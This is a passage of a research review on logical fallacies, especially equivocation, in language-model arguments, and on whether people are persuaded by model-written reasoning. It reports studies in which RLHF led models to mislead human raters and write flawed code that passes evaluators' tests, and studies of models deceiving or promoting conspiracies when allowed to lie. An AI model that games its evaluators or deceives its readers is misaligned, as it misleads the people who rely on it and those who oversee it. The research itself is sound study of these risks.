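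For each model, Richardson and colleagues calculated the human-like share of its mistakes:

share = (wrong conclusions that the theory predicted) ÷ (all wrong conclusions)

This share tended to be larger for models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.36 (p = 0.027), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The share had a similar relationship with estimated training compute, another measure of capability, which was available for 19 of the models.

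The share of a model's mistakes that are human-like fallacies can rise without the number of those fallacies rising. For example, a model with 60 human-like fallacies among 240 wrong answers has a share of 25%, while a model with 60 among 200 has a share of 30%. Across the 38 models, Arena score had no significant relationship with the number of human-like fallacies and no relationship with overall accuracy, which averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%. If accuracy stays level while the human-like share rises, the number of human-like fallacies should rise somewhat too, but the models differed so much that a small increase would be hard to detect.

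The lack of a link between capability and accuracy is also weak evidence that better models reason no better in general. Every problem was included because it tempts people into a fallacy. The scoring also accepted "nothing follows" as correct, so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%, while one that looked for an informative conclusion risked being marked wrong. The study's published prompts told models to answer immediately, and the reasoning models had a limited thinking budget. On the ordinary syllogisms that Poddar and colleagues used, accuracy rose strongly with a model's rank on the same leaderboard.

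Reversing the premises helped models much as it helps people, significantly reducing fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. With the premises reversed, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems that had misled it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% and Gemma 3 27B 20%. Order may not be the only cause, because in the one pair of prompts printed in the study, the subject also changes from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms.

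These mistakes are all in the logical form, which is why software could detect them. None is an equivocation, because the program used a single symbol and a single phrase for each property, so no word could change its sense. A model that never made these mistakes could still write an argument in which "goal" changes its meaning, since such an argument may appear to have a valid form.

### Fallacies that slip into written arguments

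In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) measured how often models commit fallacies when asked to write an argument. They asked three models to argue an assigned side on each of 100 topics, and had GPT-4 check each argument for 13 types of fallacy. They also tested a version of Llama 2 that received relevant passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how many arguments GPT-4 labelled fallacious after a plain request and after a request that defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them.

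| Model | Plain request | Request with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 21% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B with Wikipedia passages | 37% | 19% |

When the prompt did not include the warning, more than half of the fallacies from Llama 2 and Mistral were circular arguments. ChatGPT's most common fallacy was faulty generalisation. The warning removed most of the circular arguments, so the models could evidently avoid them but did not by default.

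The rates depend on GPT-4's judgement. The prompt listed the fallacies and asked whether the argument was one of them, and Singh's results suggested that questions mentioning only fallacies may encourage false alarms. Mouchel and colleagues also give no human rate for comparison, because they assumed that the human-written arguments in their dataset contained no fallacies. If GPT-4 had labelled 15% of those arguments fallacious, ChatGPT's 21% would be only six percentage points above the human rate.

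Three crowd workers saw each of GPT-4's verdicts and said whether they agreed, and the majority did 95.5% of the time. But when workers had to label 200 arguments themselves, a majority chose the same label for only 47% of them. Accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching one, so the 95.5% probably overstates how reliable the labels are.

### What training changed

Mouchel and colleagues then trained Llama 2 and Mistral to write better arguments. They first trained each model to imitate 1,968 short human-written arguments. Next, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments to pair with each human one, 7,872 in total. Standard preference-training methods use such pairs to make a model more likely to produce the good argument and less likely to produce the bad one.

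These methods treat every fallacy alike. The study's own method, called FIPO, adds a second task, in which the model also has to identify the type of fallacy. Training minimises

total loss = preference loss + 0.3 × classification loss

where a loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Mistakes about common fallacies add more to the classification loss than mistakes about rare ones.

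On 400 test topics, GPT-4 labelled 34.5% of Llama 2's arguments fallacious when the model had only learned to imitate human arguments, and 17% when it was trained with FIPO. For Mistral, the share fell from 32.5% to 19.5%. The best results from standard methods were 26% for Llama 2 and 27.75% for Mistral. Crowd workers also preferred FIPO's arguments to those of the imitation-only Llama 2 twice as often as the reverse.

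The whole improvement came from a drop in faulty generalisations, from 27.5% to 7% of Llama 2's arguments and from 23% to 9.5% of Mistral's. All other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10% for Llama 2 and stayed at about 10% for Mistral. Faulty generalisation was the most common type in the training data, so FIPO penalised mistakes about it most heavily.

Even this improvement did not carry over to new topics. On 100 topics from another debate collection, GPT-4 labelled 58% of the imitation-only Llama 2's arguments fallacious and 45% of the FIPO version's, but faulty generalisations were about as common in both (17% and 18%). Training against fallacies in general may therefore do little to reduce equivocation, which is rare in the data.

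### Fallacies on request

For the LoFa benchmark, Shen and colleagues had human annotators check each generated argument against a definition of the intended fallacy, so models can evidently write equivocal arguments when asked.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) studied whether newer models agree to such requests. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 wrote almost 24,000 replies to requests for ways to deflect a claim. The study covered whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem and red herring, but not equivocation.

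DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, while Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about half of the requests. Their refusals depended much more on the request's wording than on the claim. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request that mentioned a political campaign or an intention to manipulate, but none that asked for examples to teach debating students. In response to the teaching requests, all four models nearly always named the fallacy in the same reply. They did so much less often when a request asked for a deflection without naming a fallacy.

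Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored the replies, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The two scorers agreed closely on what counted as a refusal but less well on red herrings. One result also looks miscalculated. Kanke reports that when Claude and GPT-5.5 complied, they wrote a different fallacy from the requested one about half the time. But the reported match rates, 52.7% and 42.2%, are almost exactly the shares of those requests that the models did not refuse. The calculation probably counted refusals as mismatches, in which case both models nearly always wrote the requested fallacy when they complied.

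Models are willing to write fallacies on request, but this is little evidence of how often they commit them by accident. The labels show that a model can connect a fallacy with its name while writing it deliberately. Accidental fallacies come without labels, and the model may not notice them.

### Counting equivocations

Mouchel and colleagues published what seems to be the only direct count of equivocations in model-written arguments. They give percentages, which correspond to these numbers.

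| Arguments | Number judged | Labelled equivocation |
|---|---|---|
| Four models before training, with and without a warning | 800 | 0 |
| Twelve trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral | 4,800 | 24 |
| Six trained versions of Llama 2 on new topics | 600 | 6 |

That makes 30 equivocations in 6,200 arguments, or about 0.5%. The true rate could be quite different. GPT-4 gave each argument only one label, so an equivocation could have gone uncounted if the argument had a more obvious fault. The human checks did not test GPT-4's accuracy on equivocation separately. When Hong and colleagues tested it on fallacies of ambiguity in 2023, it misjudged about one step in six.

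The arguments were also a poor test for equivocation. The human-written ones that the trained models imitated had only 5 to 20 words, which leaves little room to use a word twice, let alone in two senses. Whately was warning about fallacies spread through a long book. Someone who uses "optimise" 50 times in a paper has far more opportunities to change its meaning than someone writing a single sentence about factory farming.

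Longer exchanges between models might be more revealing, but there is little evidence about them. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) looked for fallacies in simulated discussions about whether something was the same boat or a different one. Aristotle thought the senses of "same" were hard to separate, so the topic lends itself to equivocation. When Llama and Mistral agents argued against the others' opinions, most of their fallacious statements involved irrelevance or credibility. Circular reasoning was frequent among the Llama agents that responded to them.

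Newer models can keep to an unusual sense of a word when the text defines it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions that redefine a familiar term. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time.

A careful model might equivocate by accident if it sees only the later part of a document that defines its terms early on. A contract may define "Term" as the period from the signing date to the end date, and a paper on alignment may give "goal" a technical meaning on its second page. A model that has not seen the definition will probably read the word in its ordinary sense and continue the argument on that basis. The finished text would then use the word in two senses, although each part was consistent on its own.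 There seems to be no study of how often this happens.

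## Are people persuaded by flawed arguments that models write?

Models can persuade people of false conclusions, and people are poor at telling which of a model's factual claims are wrong. There is much less evidence about how people respond to a model's bad reasoning. In one experiment, people found arguments less convincing when they saw a fallacy in them, but they identified fallacies less accurately after a model had made the wording more emotional. No experiment seems to have tested whether people are persuaded by equivocations that models write.

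### How persuasive are current models?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by giving information. The table shows the effects in percentage points relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

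| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They then had another eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The models still led by 4.1 points.

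In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

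Persuasion also seems to be much weaker when people have not agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The subject may have come up rarely, giving the covert chatbot few chances to argue.

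Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with 19,145 participants, that models beat ordinary campaign advertisements in such experiments. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects in the real world. These arguments are less reassuring about research than about elections, because a researcher who asks a model to argue for a position and reads the answer closely is in much the same situation as a participant in the experiments.

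### Does it matter whether the facts are true?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An accidental equivocation doesn't fully fit either category. It isn't meant to deceive, and readers can inspect the reasons, but a reader who misses the change of sense has not understood what they are accepting.

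Most research on the quality of models' arguments has checked their facts, not their reasoning. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which almost 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The newest models were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

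The study then checked 466,769 factual claims from these conversations, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate. The settings that made the newest models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the combination of settings predicted to be most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

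This doesn't mean that people were persuaded *because* the claims were false. A model that makes many factual claims quickly may run out of true ones. Two results support this explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer inaccurate ones. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

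The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also suggest that the number of claims matters more for persuasion than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants rarely seemed to know when a claim was false. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

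When the researchers limited the models to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The models were then no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so this comparison can't show which change mattered. Long, fast messages may also leave readers less time to think of objections.

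Counting factual claims doesn't show whether they support the conclusion. Twenty true statements can be irrelevant to a policy, or can support it only if a key word changes its meaning. Fact-checking is especially unlikely to catch equivocation, because a checker who reads each sentence separately, in its most sensible meaning, would find nothing wrong.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz because political opinions seldom have an agreed right answer. Participants answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. For each question, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding at persuasion argued for the right or the wrong option.

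| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for right ones. But people were already right 70.2% of the time on their own, so accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise. Relative to that room, Claude's arguments for right answers had the larger effect, removing about two-fifths of people's errors, while its arguments for wrong answers removed about a fifth of their correct answers. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 had similar results, with an 8.3-point gain and a 17.5-point loss.

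Participants also became warier of the models during the quiz. With each question, they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer that Claude argued for, but not significantly less likely to accept a right one. After they stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude on 60.5% of later questions, compared with 72.6% before. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

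People could apparently decide whether to trust the model on questions they were unsure about by checking its answers to the ones they were sure about. This defence is harder to use on conceptual arguments in philosophy or AI safety, because there are few settled answers to check the model against.

The quiz can't show whether bad reasoning persuaded anyone. A model arguing for a wrong answer could have persuaded people by inventing a fact, sounding confident or drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow, and participants could not look anything up. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" might explain part of its advantage over humans. In the 2026 experiments on UK policy, however, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

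One experiment did try to keep false facts out of the models' arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories. GPT-5.2 refused almost every time.

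A model told to use only true statements can still promote a false theory by reasoning badly from them. The models became much less persuasive under this rule, so misleading inferences from true facts probably persuaded people less than false claims did. But an instruction to be accurate may also discourage a model from drawing misleading conclusions, so the experiment doesn't measure how persuasive bad reasoning is on its own. The result may also not apply to conceptual arguments, which often contain few factual claims.

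### Does it matter whether the conclusion follows?

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, looked directly at whether explanations were logically valid. Their 1,192 participants rated the truth of headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict of "true" or "false", and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

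A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.3. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.7 points and the deceptive explanation by a further 0.7. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, perhaps partly because honest explanations often agreed with what people already thought.

The researchers classified each explanation as valid or invalid. According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. GPT-3's explanation for calling the headline true was that the organisation had announced a bus tour for a different campaign. Even if the tour was real, it would not show that the headline was true.

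Danry and colleagues report that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). They take this as a sign that logical skills can protect people from misinformation. In one sentence they write that invalid explanations *increased* belief, but the negative coefficient and the rest of their discussion show that this is a slip.

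There are several reasons to doubt that people were detecting bad logic:

- The estimate for true headlines was −0.31, which is nearly as large but not statistically significant. A deceptive explanation tries to *lower* belief in a true headline. If people had rejected the invalid explanations, their belief should have been higher, and the number positive.
- The study used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each. About half of the headlines were false and roughly half of the explanations were invalid, so the main result probably depends on about seven explanations. Any of them could have been unconvincing for some other reason.
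- A valid argument for a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, while an invalid one can consist entirely of true statements. Comparing valid with invalid deceptive explanations therefore also compares different facts.

The answer key may contain mistakes too. One printed trivia example treats it as true that an aircraft's "black box" is black, and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange.

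### Emotional wording and missed fallacies

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tried to make fallacious arguments more emotional by changing only the wording and keeping the reasoning the same. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B, rewrote 200 arguments from LOGIC, the collection of teaching examples, with 40 for each of five common types of fallacy. For example, a circular argument that being overweight shortens life because it is unhealthy became "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy." Other versions added a personal story or a vivid image.

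Three people read each of the resulting 1,000 arguments and chose one of the five fallacies or "none". They labelled about 91% of the original arguments fallacious and 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions, with a macro F1 of about 48%, compared with 56.3% for the originals. The score fell most, to 38.0%, when Qwen3-32B used words with strong positive or negative associations.

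Some of this drop may come from changes to the arguments. In an earlier check of eight models, including these four, the rewriting preserved the original fallacy in 89% of cases. The researchers then selected the models and methods that best preserved the fallacies, but some rewritten arguments may still not have matched their labels. The study also included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether emotional wording made people worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy.

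On average, readers rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Whether readers thought they saw a fallacy in an argument was a much better predictor of how convincing they found it. The table shows average ratings by the type of fallacy readers thought they saw, in standard deviations above or below each reader's own average.

| What the reader saw | Average convincingness |
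|---|---|
| No fallacy | +0.905 |
| Circular claim | +0.110 |
| Appeal to popularity | +0.038 |
| False cause or ad hominem | Below average |
| Faulty generalisation | −0.155 |

Circular arguments may do relatively well because they are valid. The large gap between "no fallacy" and the rest is harder to interpret, because noticing a fallacy could make an argument less convincing, but people who already agree with a conclusion may also be less likely to look for a fallacy. Readers gave 59% of the arguments the lowest possible rating, so the study provides little evidence about fallacies in arguments that a careful person might take seriously.

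Readers who felt fear or sadness named the fallacy correctly less often than those who felt no emotion, while those who felt enjoyment did so most often. Readers who felt any of these three emotions also rated the arguments as more convincing. Enjoyment may have made readers more receptive without making them less critical. These comparisons depend on the emotions readers reported, which often differed from the ones the arguments were meant to evoke.

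### Which studies separate bad reasoning from false facts?

An ideal experiment would show two groups the same true premises, then give one group a conclusion that follows from them and the other a conclusion that doesn't. For equivocation, researchers could write two versions of an argument that differ only in whether a key word keeps the same meaning, and measure how much each version changes readers' belief in the conclusion. The main experiments on models and human readers fall short of this in different ways.

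| Study | What varied | Does it separate bad reasoning from false facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025 | Models, training and strategies | No, it checks only the facts |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | Human or AI persuader; length and speed of messages | No, it checks only the facts |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues | Right or wrong answer | No, the persuader could use either |
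| Costello and colleagues | Direction of the argument; whether the model could lie | Partly, by discouraging false facts |
| Danry and colleagues | Truth of the verdict; presence of an explanation | Partly, since valid and invalid explanations also contain different facts |
| Chen, Greschner and colleagues | Emotional wording | It mostly keeps the reasoning fixed, but has no sound arguments for comparison |

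The studies by Costello and Danry both suggest that false facts are more persuasive than bad inferences from true ones. But the bad inferences in these studies were probably easier to notice than a shift between two related senses of "goal".

A model can also write a persuasive argument without being able to analyse it. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) had people and models debate informally, then asked models about the structure of the same debates. The models changed the beliefs of both opponents and audiences, but they could not reliably judge the quality of an argument or say whether a claim had supporting premises. So a persuasive answer is poor evidence that the model could check its own reasoning for words that change meaning.

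### Training on human approval

Many developers train models partly on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, this has three steps.

1. People compare or rate a model's answers.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings.
3. Further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

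This method rewards answers that look correct to the people who rate them. Suppose raters approve 90% of sound arguments, 60% of arguments with a hidden equivocation and 10% of arguments with an obvious mistake. A model that can't find a sound argument can raise its approval from 10% to 60% by replacing obvious mistakes with hidden equivocations, although its answers will be just as wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's answers with the known correct answers, before and after ordinary RLHF training. They found that models could learn to convince people that wrong answers were right, even though nobody had trained them to deceive. In a programming task, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all the human evaluators' tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained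 fewer of the common errors that people look for.

Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (U for "unintended"), in contrast to misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model. They conclude that a method's success at detecting the deliberate kind is a poor guide to whether it will detect the unintended kind. Similarly, a checker that catches equivocation in arguments written to contain it might miss equivocation that survived training because human raters overlooked it.

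Later evidence on how training affects accuracy is mixed. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 study, a program generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one that a reward model, trained to predict how much each reply would change people's opinions, scored highest. For two Llama 3.1 models, this method made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing their persuasiveness.

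The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o that, according to the researchers, differed only in the training done after the model's initial training on text. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about this later training to show whether training on human approval caused these differences. None of these results measures fallacies, so training on approval could make factual errors more common but have little effect on reasoning.

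### Are people more critical when they suspect AI?

In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan studied, people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. But this may not make them harder to persuade. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages changed their views by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels.

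People may even be more open to an opposing view when they think it comes from AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a series of experiments in which people were more willing to listen to such a message, share its counterarguments and look for more information about them. They also felt less hostile towards the other side. One possible explanation for all three results is that people examine an AI's arguments more closely but don't react to the AI as a political opponent. Suspicion could also be an effect rather than a cause, if people guess that a partner is an AI because its arguments seem weak.

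Warning readers that a text comes from AI doesn't help them find a particular fault in it. Teaching might help more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching about AI had a protective effect, but learning about AI is different from learning to recognise a fallacy.

### Can AI teach people about fallacies?

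*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a tutor that uses GPT-4o to discuss fallacious passages from US presidential debates. The student defends the passage, and the tutor tries to show what is wrong with it. The tutor divides the student's argument into a claim, its evidence and the assumption linking the two. It then chooses one response, such as asking for evidence, questioning the assumption or refuting the whole argument. A second model checks that the reply follows the chosen approach.

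Asking about the linking assumption could help people detect equivocation. In the earlier argument that no woman is rational, the tutor could ask what connects being human with being male, which would make the two senses of "man" obvious. The study did not test this.

Twenty people talked to both LFTutor and a GPT-4o tutor with simpler instructions. They rated LFTutor more helpful (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35) and better at asking for evidence and keeping to the subject. The study did not test whether participants were better at recognising fallacies afterwards.

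In conversations with simulated students, LFTutor also avoided changing its stance 87.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the simpler tutor, as scored by another model. This is useful if the passage is fallacious. But the tutor always starts by assuming that it is, and participants had judged both passages in the human test to be logically valid. If a student defends a sound argument well, the tutor could still teach them to see a fallacy where there is none.

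## How well do models judge arguments in philosophy and AI safety?

Models are getting steadily better at judging arguments in philosophy and AI safety. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led an index of these abilities with 73.6 out of 100, but the best achievable score is estimated to be about 91. Weaker models often gave high ratings to worthless objections. None of the tests scores equivocation separately, though one well-documented mistake by an older Claude model seems to involve it.

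### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

Nobody can grade a model's verdict on whether utilitarianism is true or whether a chatbot is conscious, because these questions have no agreed answers. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts rate arguments instead of conclusions.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that in some cases, such as the trolley problem, the rightness of an action seems to depend on more than its consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on how good these objections are. Both are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them, but the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim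 to finite cases. The objection about consequences is more central, though it will always rely on intuition.

The approach assumes that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, and that rating arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues support the first assumption by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. To support the second, they say only that people usually weigh arguments when they decide philosophical questions.

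Raters can't always avoid judging the conclusion. If a position openly depends on a disputed claim, such as that God exists, and an objection simply denies it, rating the objection means taking a side on that claim.

### What the dataset contains

Each item in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of a position and a critique that argues against it. In September 2025, LMCA had 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, usually without seeing who had written it. Rating a short critique took them about 5 to 15 minutes.

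| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
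| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. To choose an overall rating, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A critique that completely refutes the position might get only 0.5 if the text is confused and mistaken.

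One position is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique describes a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, the voter does better by supporting only A, so strategy still matters. One expert gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both experts gave an overall rating of 0.35. Because raters often differ on centrality and strength but roughly agree on the product, Cooper and colleagues never score models on centrality or strength alone.

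### How the ratings deal with ambiguity

The clarity rating measures how well a reader can pin down a critique's meaning after some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof would score 1. A mostly understandable critique with real ambiguities scores about 0.8, and a very vague or ambiguous one with a recognisable direction scores about 0.5. Cooper and colleagues included this rating partly because of obfuscated arguments, whose errors are hard to locate.

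The position can be ambiguous too. Raters then give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings should get a very low score.

This rule would work well for equivocal positions, such as the earlier argument that the law of gravity must have a lawmaker. If a critique's only point is that nobody enacted the law of gravity, the argument still stands for a reader who takes "law" to mean a regularity in nature. A critique that identifies both senses and shows that the argument fails on each would deserve a high rating. A model could therefore earn credit on LMCA for recognising such a critique. But the published scores don't separate these cases from other objections, so they don't show how well a model handles equivocation.

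### Finding the "ought" in an argument

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish what anyone ought to do. One position in LMCA claims to refute this with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

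The argument is valid, and according to the position, both premises are purely factual. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". It does, but only in describing what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believed that nobody has any moral obligations could still accept the premise.

Another critique correctly locates the problem in premise 2, even though that premise doesn't contain the word "ought". The conclusion follows only if premise 2 implies the moral claim that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they really ought to do it.

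The table compares Claude Opus 4's ratings of the mistaken critique with the average ratings of three experts. It also shows how the experts rated the correct critique.

| Dimension | Mistaken critique, experts | Mistaken critique, Claude Opus 4 | Correct critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
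| Overall | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Opus 4 identified premise 1 as a description of a belief, but then judged that the premise "smuggles in normative content" because of what the belief is about. Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes, and a fairly typical case of a model reaching the wrong verdict without much reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

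The mistaken critique arguably equivocates on "contains an ought", which can mean that a premise mentions an obligation or that it asserts one. Premise 1 mentions an obligation without asserting one, so it can still be purely factual. It would defeat the position only if it asserted an obligation. The objection therefore works only if the reader confuses the two senses, as Opus 4 seems to have done.

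All three experts still gave the mistaken critique full marks for clarity, presumably because they could easily tell what it claimed. An argument can seem clear even when it changes the sense of a word, so the clarity rating can't replace a rating of equivocation.

### Results from 2025

The main score in the 2025 study is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares two critiques of the same position at a time. The error is 0 if the model ranks them in the same order as the human rater, the difference between the two human ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it rates them equally. Cooper rated the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and 1, so a model that reversed them would get an error of 1. Reversing two critiques rated 0.43 and 0.45 would give an error of only 0.02. The study averages the errors for each position and then across positions.

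| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

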